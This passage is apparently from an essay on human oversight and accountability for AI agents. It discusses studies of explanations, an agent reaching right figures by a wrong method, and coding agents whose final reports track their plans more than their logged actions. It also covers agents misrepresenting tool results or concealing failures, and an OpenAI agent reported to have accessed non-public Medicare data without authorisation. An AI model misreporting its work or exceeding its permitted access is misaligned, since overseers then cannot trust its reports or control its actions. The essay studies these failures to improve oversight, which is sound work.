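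This argument is conceptual and doesn't show how often transparency fails. Part of it is weaker if transparency means information in a form that a given audience can use, since a roomful of unsorted records would not qualify. The objection about power still applies under that definition, because the owner of Northgate Print could understand exactly why she hasn't been paid and have no way to make the company pay. Ananny and Crawford accept that access to code may be necessary to hold a system accountable, but deny that it is sufficient.

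Making people's reasons visible can also change how they work. In her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that transparency leads people to conceal their real reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen develops this criticism in *Transparency is Surveillance* and adds a consequence he considers worse. Experts who won't or can't deceive may act only on reasons that outsiders can follow, and so lose much of the benefit of their expertise. For example, an experienced clerk may sense that an invoice is wrong before she can say why. If she has to choose a reason from a menu to hold the payment, and none fits, she may let it through. Nguyen is writing about making expert work transparent to the public, so his argument applies less to records that only other experienced clerks will read.

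### Do explanations help people reject wrong outputs?

Early experiments suggest that explaining an AI system's output may not help people tell good outputs from bad ones. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with language models answering general knowledge questions, although people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or noticed inconsistencies.

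In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who could follow an explanation but would struggle to solve the problem themselves. The researchers recruited high school graduates online and showed each of them eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, along with an AI's answer to each. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly identified as right or wrong.

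There were five groups of 25. The first saw only the answers. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before it answers, and the third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth read an argument that the answer was right, and the fifth read arguments for and against it. A different model wrote these arguments afterwards.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
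|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers, whether or not they are correct. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted more right answers than those who saw no explanation, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. Showing arguments both for and against an answer appeared to help most, but each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance, and the main results include no significance tests. It is safer to conclude that none of the explanations made people good at spotting wrong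 answers, since even the best group accepted nearly half of them.

Participants' sense of having understood was unreliable. They most often found the one-sided argument helpful for seeing how the AI had reached its answer (83% of responses), although a different model had written it afterwards. They found the actual reasoning trace helpful in only 56.5% of responses. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, of which only 56% were right.

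Two other experiments had conflicting results on whether explanations help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's prediction relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Adding explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and average accuracy did not improve. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and found a large benefit. With a language model's explanation, participants recovered from 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its prediction. They also agreed with more of its right answers (89.2% against 62.5%).

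The task may explain the difference. An LSAT question generally includes the facts a reader needs to check an argument about it, so a bad explanation can expose a bad answer. A reader who can't check the physics can judge the explanation only by its fluency. If so, an explanation helps when it directs people to something they can verify.

Research on fact-checking fits this account. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that few people open the sources an AI system links to. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants gave most weight to the underlying evidence, whether or not they also had an explanation. They engaged with sources much more when the evidence appeared next to the AI's output, and they used explanations mainly as a sign of where the system might be unreliable. Seeing the supplier's verified account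 number beside the number the agent used would probably help the payments clerk more than reading a paragraph on why the agent believes the two match.

Explaining how an agent did its work may be riskier than explaining a single answer. In an exploratory study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve people three kinds of summary of a browser agent's completed tasks. Participants recognized a wrong result 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is tentative. But participants who accepted a wrong result often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

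### A right answer from a wrong method

Overseers of an agent must also decide whether they care how it reached a good result. Passi and Singh studied this in a computational biology laboratory, where a team was testing whether coding agents could do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept. They use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a person asks for and what the agent does. The agent may misread the goal, understand the goal but plan badly, or depart from a good plan while carrying it out.

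One task used video data on fruit flies that the researchers had exposed to a small light. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and off. It should have followed the lab's usual method, which was to average each fly's speed under each condition and then average across the flies. It produced a tidy file whose figures fell within the permitted margin of error, so the file would have passed a check of the output alone.

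When the researchers reconstructed what the agent had done, they found that it had used one fly with a lot of data to represent the whole group instead of doing the calculation for each fly. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a less typical fly, the same method would have given a wrong answer.

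The payments agent could similarly copy last month's amount for a cleaning contractor instead of reading the new invoice. As long as the fee stays the same, every payment is correct, and the clerk who compares payments with invoices finds nothing wrong. Unless someone has looked at the agent's steps, the company discovers the fault only when the fee changes.

The team also disagreed about how much of the method to specify in the agent's instructions. Sparse instructions left the agent to supply its own method, which made its assumptions easier to see. Detailed instructions helped it more, but could give away so much of the solution that success revealed little about its competence. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions. An organisation may therefore have to choose, at least during testing, between an agent that performs well and one whose weaknesses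 are easy to see.

Passi and Singh's examples come from one laboratory and don't show how common such faults are, but the fly case shows that an output check can pass a result the agent produced by an unacceptable method. How much this matters depends on the work. Scientists need a valid method because others must be able to trust and reproduce the result. A company may tolerate an odd method of making payments, as long as it keeps producing correct ones.

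### Why an agent's own account can mislead

The researchers had to study the agent's work afterwards to find the fault. Reading the agent's stated reasons would be quicker, but they may leave out what drove its action. A language model generates its stated reasoning as text, like the rest of its output. When it writes that reasoning before answering, the text becomes part of its input and can influence the answer, but other influences may never appear in the text. Palod and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that models' stated reasoning does not always reflect how they reached their answers. Palod and colleagues also cite evidence that whether a reasoning trace is correct is only loosely related to whether the answer is. Users of the leading commercial models generally see a summary of the reasoning, which can leave out more.

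Before it pays the wrong Northgate supplier, the agent might write, "The supplier's name and bank details match." The sentence is plausible because people write things like it before they approve a payment. If the trace shows that the agent never opened the record for Northgate Print, the clerk knows it didn't compare the details. But if the agent opened both suppliers' records, the trace won't show why it chose the wrong one.

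Stated reasons still have some use. If the agent writes that two suppliers must be the same because their names are similar, the clerk has good reason to stop the payment. But a sensible explanation is much weaker evidence that the payment is right.

An agent's final report also leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. It compares each agent's stated plan, its final report, and the log of its actions, which the surrounding software records independently of the agent. The logs contained 355,942 actions in total, and the reports mentioned about one in eleven. A language model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, counted by type of action.

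A summary should leave things out, so these figures don't by themselves show a fault. More worryingly, the reports covered about the same share of actions whether or not a person later had to correct the work, so a developer can't tell from a report's coverage whether something has gone wrong.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports follow the original plan when the agent has departed from it. For each report, they calculated the share of its actions that appear in the same order in the plan, then subtracted the share that appear in the same order in the log. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did. Suppose the payments agent plans to read the invoice, check the order, check the bank details and pay, but only reads the invoice and pays. If it reports that it checked the order, checked the bank details and paid, all three reported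 steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report shifted towards the plan, though reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. So when an agent does something other than what it planned, a reader is more likely to get an account of the plan. The study sorted actions into only six broad types, such as reading and writing, so it could miss an agent that read the wrong file. It also covered only coding agents, and 83% of the sessions came from one product, Claude Code.

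Even an accurate account of the agent's steps can end with a false report of success. The agent may report an invoice as paid once the payment system accepts the instruction, but the bank may reject the payment the next morning. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents also misrepresented what their tools had returned or wrote reports that concealed failures. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends checking success against evidence from outside the model's own account, which for a payment would be the bank statement.

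A company that uses a second AI model to check the agent's reports would have to test that model too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge whether the log supported the agents' claims, then coded 99 of those claims by hand. They found 63 unsupported, but the model had accepted 37 of these, so they drew no conclusions from its verdicts on whether claims were true. They had chosen the 99 claims to cover the model's different verdicts, so the figures don't show how often agents make false claims in general.

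### How much should an overseer see?

If an agent's account of itself is unreliable, the overseer can be shown everything that happened instead, but the full record may be too long to read in the time available. In a case Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading them would take about half an hour, whereas the payments clerk has 14.4 seconds per invoice.

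Passi and Singh recommend "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, in which developers choose information that suits the task and the person, and show it while there is still time to act. An expert doing high-stakes work may need detailed traces, while a novice may need alerts and simple summaries. Some experimental evidence supports redesigning what overseers see. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared a visual display of coding agents' work with an ordinary log, and reports that people understood the work and located errors faster and more accurately with the display. The test was narrow, using ten traces from real sessions with one question on each.

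Ryo showed Passi and Singh how well a simple display can work. To check an analysis of how flies walk, he plotted the positions of a left and a right leg over time. A walking fly moves these legs alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls. If that doesn't happen, he knows at a glance that something went wrong earlier in the analysis.

He also described an error that such a plot may not show. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between the two without allowing for this can put every label one video frame out. The code still runs without errors and the plot looks plausible, so a display chosen to reveal one kind of fault can wrongly reassure people about another.

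The same trade-off would arise for the payments clerk. Suppose she normally catches 8 of the agent's 20 daily errors. The company gives her a display that flags mismatched bank details, and she now catches 95% of the errors it flags. Because she trusts the display, she catches only 10% of the rest. If 12 of the 20 errors involve bank details, she catches about 12 errors a day, up from 8. If only 5 of the 20 later involve bank details, she catches about 6, fewer than she did without the display. She will still catch 95% of the flagged errors, so the company may not notice the decline.

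Whoever chooses what to display has an interest in the result. A developer may prefer to show what its agent does well, and a deployer may prefer a screen that lets a clerk approve payments quickly. Even an honest designer will repeat the agent's mistakes if the display is built from the agent's own account. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared their summaries by hand, they marked a requirement as met if the agent had recorded it as met in its trace, even where the agent had not met it.

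The people in that study wanted an overview with the option to look at the details. They ranked the full trace best for checking the agent's work, although they liked it least overall. But they still accepted many wrong results, even though the full trace was available throughout. Access to the details is more useful to someone with the time and a reason to use them. A company can give the clerk a short display and keep the complete record for an auditor, who examines a random sample of payments, including ones the display never flagged. An auditor who compared this sample with suppliers' records and bank statements could discover that the agent confuses similar names, and the developer could then add a warning about this to the clerk's screen.

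## Does oversight make someone accountable?

An auditor may find out how the €4,800 owed to Northgate Print went to Northgate Paint instead, but nobody has to answer for it just because she reports it. Supporters of human oversight expect an overseer to solve this problem, because there will always be a person to ask. Whether that works depends on what accountability requires and whether the overseer is the right person to hold accountable.

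### What accountability consists of

The idea of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament. The actor must explain itself to the forum, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences.

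The relation is weaker if any one of these parts is missing. Suppose the head of accounts reports to the company's board on the agent's errors. If she has no obligation to report, she can stay silent after a month with many errors. If she only publishes an error rate on the company's website, she informs the public without justifying anything to anyone. If the board can't question her, it must accept whatever account she gives, and if it can't judge her answers or act on them, she has little reason to improve them. Bovens prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because consequences can be informal, such as damage to a reputation. They only have to be possible, so the board has still held her accountable if it accepts her explanation.

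This definition doesn't require anyone to have watched the agent. But Bovens also notes that when many people contribute to a decision, outsiders struggle to tell who was responsible, which helps explain why an organisation might want to name an overseer. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, question the person at the top, hold every member responsible, or judge each person on their own contribution. Naming a clerk in advance fits the last approach only if the clerk's contribution made a difference.

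### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally obtained non-public data without authorisation from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what followed, using emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

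OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the access, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Agency staff saw it almost 36 hours later, and the Prime Minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

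OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October and apologised. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that its response "was not good enough", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

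By October, most parts of Bovens's definition of accountability were in place. The company had given an explanation to a forum that could question it and pass judgement. It explained the delay more fully than the access itself, which Kwon described as accidental. A forum can still ask what precautions a company took against an accident.

The obligation was much weaker. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told parliament that companies currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, and that they would welcome a duty to do so, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report that relays Reuters. No Australian forum could ask questions about the incident until September, because none knew it had happened.

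Formal consequences have been slight. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a report by the news aggregator Head Topics. When journalists asked Prime Minister Anthony Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law, he did not answer directly. OpenAI did receive bad publicity, and Kwon said it would now notify affected parties immediately and monitor its models more closely during training.

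The larger consequences may be for future cases. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review it had commissioned. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that it plans a regulator that can impose penalties. One recommendation suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a harmful model and does not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Another is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as the AI incident blog Bot Mutiny quotes it in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no duty and sets no start date.

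The Australian government had its own conduct to explain, including the nine days its agencies took to pass on the news. It published the review's recommendations but not its findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The emails and messages became public on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

OpenAI discovered the incident by reviewing its agents' past runs, a form of systemic oversight, and without that review there would have been no hearing. But the people who did the review worked for the company that had the most to explain, and the company chose when to tell anyone else.

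### A liable company and no overseer

By contrast, a small Canadian case had a clear consequence but hardly any explanation. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

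In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal member took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

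The tribunal found the airline liable even though nobody had approved the chatbot's answer before Moffatt read it and the airline had not explained how the chatbot worked. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerns a system that gave information instead of carrying out a task. Its reasoning would still fit the payments agent, because the company owes the supplier €4,800 under their contract whether a clerk, an agent or nobody checked the payment.

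Liability of this kind therefore does not require an overseer. The reason for having one must be something that compensation does not provide, such as a person who is morally responsible for what happened.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be no one who can justly be held responsible for what some machines do. We hold people responsible for a machine's conduct only if they had enough control over it, which means they could know how it would behave and do something about it. A machine that learns while it operates can behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. It would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for that behaviour, and the machine can't be responsible itself. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a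 gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap is weaker when people can predict the kind of harm but not when it will happen. The company doesn't know which of tomorrow's 2,000 invoices its agent will get wrong, but it knows about 20 will go wrong, and it chose to use the agent anyway. The gap is more plausible when the kind of harm is new. In June 2026, a company might have found it harder to foresee that an agent looking up health spending would enter a government portal without permission, but it would be harder to claim this the next time an agent did so.

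In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), a paper mainly about weapons, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven reply that a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing. On their account, a person does not have to approve each action.

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have behaved differently had those reasons been different. If the payments agent pays invoices only because the goods have arrived, it should not pay when they haven't. Baum and colleagues describe later work by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who separate immediate reasons from more distant ones such as plans and values. A self-driving car may brake and merge correctly in response to the traffic but fail to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather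 than quickly. Likewise, the payments agent might match every invoice correctly but pay small suppliers last, although the company has promised to pay them first.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to be in a position to accept moral responsibility for its effects. An engineer might meet this condition without seeing any individual payments. The clerk sees every payment but may not meet it, because she has 14.4 seconds for each and nobody has told her that the agent confuses similar names.

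Tracking does not specify whose reasons count. The company may want to delay payment to keep its cash, while the supplier needs the money to pay her staff. Baum and colleagues report a related criticism by Herman Veluwenkamp, who holds that a system should respond to good reasons, not just to whatever motivates its user. But some good reasons apply to everyone, so knowing that a system responds to them would not tell us who is responsible for the system.

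The two conditions are more useful before a company starts using an agent than after something has gone wrong. They give the company a reason not to use an agent that nobody suitable understands. If the company uses one anyway, the conditions show that control was missing, but they don't by themselves make anyone accountable for the harm.

### The overseer who takes the blame

A company could try to fill the gap by appointing an overseer who meets the tracing condition only on paper. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it. She calls this operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

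Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. An indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve was shut. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Elish argues that accounts of the accident emphasised human error, although the control room made the reactor's condition hard to see. A clerk whose screen shows "paid" once the agent has sent an instruction to the bank is in a similar position, though much less is at stake.

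Passi and Singh see the same risk for people who use AI agents. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that "you're always in control", because the agent would ask for permission before consequential actions and users could interrupt it. Passi and Singh read this as making the user responsible. Offering users control makes it easier to blame them for not using it, even if they couldn't have known they needed to.

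Experiments suggest the public sometimes treats human supervisors in this way. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated counterparts when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people to judge imagined accidents in which a car with two drivers, each human or machine, killed a pedestrian. In some versions, one driver was in charge and the other could intervene, much as an overseer can. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

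Approving an AI's output can also protect a person from blame. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories about a doctor. In every story, an AI system recommended either a standard or an unusual dose of a drug, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. A doctor who rejected an unusual recommendation and gave the standard dose received no comparable protection.

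Both experiments used imagined cases, and neither involved an agent carrying out a long task. Together they make it unlikely that overseers always become crumple zones. They also suggest that the clerk has an uncomfortable incentive to approve routine payments. If she approves one that turns out to be wrong, she can say she agreed with the system, but if she blocks one and the supplier stops deliveries, the decision is hers alone. Either result is compatible with Green's charge that oversight lets institutions avoid blame, because attention stays on whether the clerk behaved reasonably rather than on why the company designed her job that way.

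### Answerable without being at fault

Baum and colleagues try to close the responsibility gap without making anyone a scapegoat. They argue that whoever sets an agent's limits is answerable for what it does, even if that person did nothing wrong.

Their argument starts from the duties that come with a role. A driver must guard against collisions, and a surgeon against harming the patient. The research leader whose agent handles her correspondence owes guidance to her students and confidentiality to her collaborators. She guards against harm by setting limits on the agent, checking what it does and revising the limits. Doing this properly is therefore how she carries out her duty, so nobody has to assign her responsibility for it separately.

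They combine this with the legal philosopher Antony Duff's principle that what people must answer for afterwards depends on what they had a duty to guard against beforehand. Suppose the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. Under Matthias's approach, we would ask whether the research leader could have predicted or controlled that message, and she probably couldn't have. Baum and colleagues ask whether the limits she set protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she inspected the agent's work often enough given the risks.

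Being answerable means being open to a legitimate demand for reasons, which is different from deserving blame. The research leader might justify what happened by showing that it was not a mistake. She might offer an excuse, admitting that the limits were flawed but explaining why nobody could fairly have expected her to notice. She might also reply that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent did not cause it. If she can give none of these replies, she can still acknowledge the harm and apologise. The people whose interests the limits should have protected have standing to demand an answer, even when no one can work out why the agent acted as it did.

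The case is hardest when the research leader set sensible limits, inspected the work carefully and could not have foreseen the harm. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable for an outcome only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and when a harm is unforeseeable there seems to be no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply from their co-author Maximilian Kiener, who accepts that answerability requires an opportunity but says that it can come earlier. The research leader could not have stopped that particular message, but she could take precautions against breaches of confidence in general. She took them for the same reasons that count against the breach, and in that sense she did respond to those reasons. Her answerability is "strict", as it is for some legal offences, because it doesn't depend on intention or negligence.

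This is persuasive as an account of what people can reasonably demand. After the Northgate payment, the supplier is entitled to ask the company what precautions it took. The company could begin its answer with "we could not have predicted this one", but it could not use that as a reason to refuse to answer. The account also fits what the Australian committee wanted from OpenAI better than a search for someone who intended or foresaw the access does.

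But oversight matters less to this argument than it first appears to. Anyone who decides to delegate to an agent has the opportunity to take precautions, so a company that set no limits on its agent is just as answerable as one that did. Baum and colleagues accept this when they say that a person is answerable whether or not she went through the formal steps of oversight. Oversight changes the answer she can give, because a careful overseer can show the limits she set, the checks she made and the revisions that followed.

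### Luck and unequal control

Suppose two companies use the same agent with the same limits, but one has two suppliers called Northgate and its agent pays the wrong one. Only that company has a mistaken payment to explain. Philosophers call this moral luck, meaning that people's moral position seems to depend on things they did not control. In Bernard Williams's example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He must face the child's parents, although he has done nothing worse than other careful drivers.

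Baum and colleagues accept that luck remains. In their view, it affects whether a person's answer justifies her conduct, excuses it or exposes her to blame, but not whether she had a duty to answer for harms of that kind. They add that taking on a role partly means accepting this sort of luck. Their reply works well when answering takes little time or effort. Explaining a misdirected payment to a supplier takes ten minutes, and it seems fair to expect that of a blameless person. But an investigation that keeps a clerk off work for three months amounts to punishment, and she may face it only because her company's suppliers have similar names.

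A further problem arises when the person who sets an agent's limits has little control over the decisions that constrain them. Suppose the head of accounts asks the clerk to write the limits, but has already chosen the agent, decided that no payment may wait more than a day and refused to pay for a verified supplier list. The clerk is now the person who set the limits. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer may constrain what someone in her position can write. In their account, she can plead those constraints as an excuse, and others can be answerable too. But she is protected only if the forum listens to her excuse and then calls the head of accounts. If it stops with the clerk, strict answerability has led it to the person Elish warns about, who takes the blame despite having little control.

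Their theory also covers only a single person who supervises one or more agents. It excludes cases where an institution sets the limits, there are several overseers, or agents negotiate among themselves, so it does not apply to most companies, including OpenAI. Courts and parliaments already hold companies accountable, as the Medicare and Air Canada cases illustrate, but explaining why an institution should be accountable when it is not at fault would need further argument.

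### Sharing responsibility by what each party could change

Another approach is to look at everyone who could have prevented the harm and hold each responsible for what they could have changed. Passi and Singh recommend something close to this. The people who build an agent decide how easy it is to inspect and steer. The organisations that deploy it decide whether the people supervising it have the time, authority and expertise to act on what they find. In the Northgate case, the division might look like this:

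| Party | What they could have changed | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the agent chooses between similar names, and whether it warns of doubtful matches | The company's supplier list and staffing |
| Company's management | Unique supplier numbers, spending limits and the time allowed for each check | The agent's underlying model |
| Clerk | Whether to hold this payment, if she could see that the account was wrong | The pace of work and what her screen shows |
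| Employee who ordered the leaflets | Whether the order carried the supplier's full name and number | Anything after the order went in |

This protects the clerk better than asking first who was supervising the agent. It also directs questions to people who can address the cause. A developer that must explain the name-matching fault has a reason to fix it for every customer, which one clerk could not do, however careful.

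But control does not divide neatly into shares. The developer could have prevented the payment by improving the agent, management by using unique supplier numbers, and perhaps the clerk by holding the payment. If each of them could have stopped it alone, their shares of control add up to far more than 100%. Splitting the €4,800 between them would therefore be a decision about who should bear the cost, not a measurement of control. In practice, each party may also blame the others, leaving the supplier to spend months writing to all of them. And if nobody could have changed anything that mattered, this approach does not close the gap Matthias identified.

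Baum and colleagues avoid some of these problems by not dividing answerability and by treating compensation as a separate question. Two parties can each owe a complete explanation, just as two witnesses can each owe the whole truth. The approaches can therefore be combined. The supplier asks the company that owed her the money, which must answer fully and pay her. The company can then demand an explanation from the developer, and the two can split the cost according to what each could have changed. The clerk explains what she saw and did, and deserves blame only if she neglected something she had the means to do.

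### Is it worth having a person decide?

The discussion so far treats the overseer as a means to an end, such as fewer errors or a clear answer after a harm. Some people also value having a human make certain decisions for its own sake. The philosopher John Tasioulas, in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), argues that how someone reaches a decision can matter as well as its outcome. A person who refuses a request can take responsibility for refusing, and can change her mind if she hears a good objection. An agent can produce reasons on demand, but there may be nobody who was persuaded by them or is willing to take responsibility for them.

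Part of this case assumes that people know their own motives better than they do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their behaviour that did not match what had influenced it. The clerk who blocks an invoice may sincerely cite a formatting error when she was irritated by the supplier's last phone call. Asking for her reasons may not reveal the cause, but her answer commits her to a standard that she can apply to other suppliers and that a colleague can hold her to.

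In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examined several possible grounds for a legal right to have a person decide, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons. He concluded that none justifies a general right. He proposed instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would let people challenge a system that is inaccurate or discriminatory.

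Requiring a person to make decisions can lead to many more mistakes. Suppose the company receives 2,000 disputes a year from suppliers whose invoices it has refused. If its agent decides 1% of them wrongly and its clerks 3%, using clerks means 60 wrong decisions instead of 20. Every supplier gains a person to question, but 40 more suppliers lose money they should have received. Those 40 could reasonably prefer being paid to having a person to question.

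For most invoice disputes, then, it makes sense to let the more accurate system decide and let suppliers appeal to a person. That person must form her own view of the decision and be able to reverse it, because a clerk who only reads out the agent's explanation does no more than a letter could. The argument for having a person decide from the start is stronger when the decision condemns someone as well as costing her money. If the company removes a supplier for suspected fraud, she may fairly want a person to make that accusation, hear her reply and be ready to withdraw it, even if the agent is right slightly more often.

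## Does oversight make AI trustworthy, or only trusted?

A company can easily tell its suppliers that a clerk checks every payment its agent makes, and this may reassure them at once. Whether it should reassure them depends on how many errors the clerk stops, which the suppliers usually cannot find out.

### Trust that matches the system

Long before there were AI agents, Lee and See (2004) described in *Trust in Automation* two mistakes people make in relying on machines. Misuse is relying on automation in a way that violates the assumptions it depends on, and disuse is rejecting capabilities it has. If the clerk sees that the payments agent reads dates and totals well and so lets it choose between two suppliers called Northgate, she is misusing it. Retyping the dates and totals herself would be disuse. Calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do, guards against both mistakes.

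Trust can also match a system's abilities by luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) therefore considers what causes the trust. In its account, a person trusts an AI system to do something specific, called a contract, and accepts a risk in doing so. The contract might be that the payments agent pays only accounts on a verified list. The agent is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it is capable of keeping it, and a person's trust is warranted if that capability causes the trust.

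In one proposed test of whether trust is warranted, researchers measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. If trust stays the same, something other than the system's quality was causing it, such as a polished interface. Trust of this kind is unwarranted even when the system is good, although in that case the user comes to no harm.

The test also applies to an overseer. Suppose the company replaces a clerk who catches 70% of errors with one who catches none. If suppliers trust the payments as much as before, their trust did not depend on the first clerk's skill.

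Jacovi and colleagues also show why a system's overall error rate is a poor guide to when to trust it. They imagine a model that is right only half the time but does better on some kinds of case. A user who knows which kinds can trust it on those cases. Similarly, if nearly all the payments agent's errors involve changed bank details, a clerk who knows this can focus on those invoices.

### Relying on a machine and trusting a company

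Some philosophers object that nobody can trust a machine. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that trust differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed and not just disappointed. Someone whose alarm clock fails may be angry, but the clock has not betrayed her. Mark Ryan applied a similar distinction to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020). He thinks what people call trust in AI is really reliance, because an AI system has no feelings towards anyone and nobody can hold it responsible. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

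One reply is that people who say they trust an AI system really trust those behind it. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) observes that job applicants and borrowers rarely see an algorithm's training data or test results. They judge it by the organisation that uses it, so their trust is partly trust in institutions. Jacovi and colleagues' idea of a contract fits this reply, because they chose the word partly to imply that the developer has an obligation.

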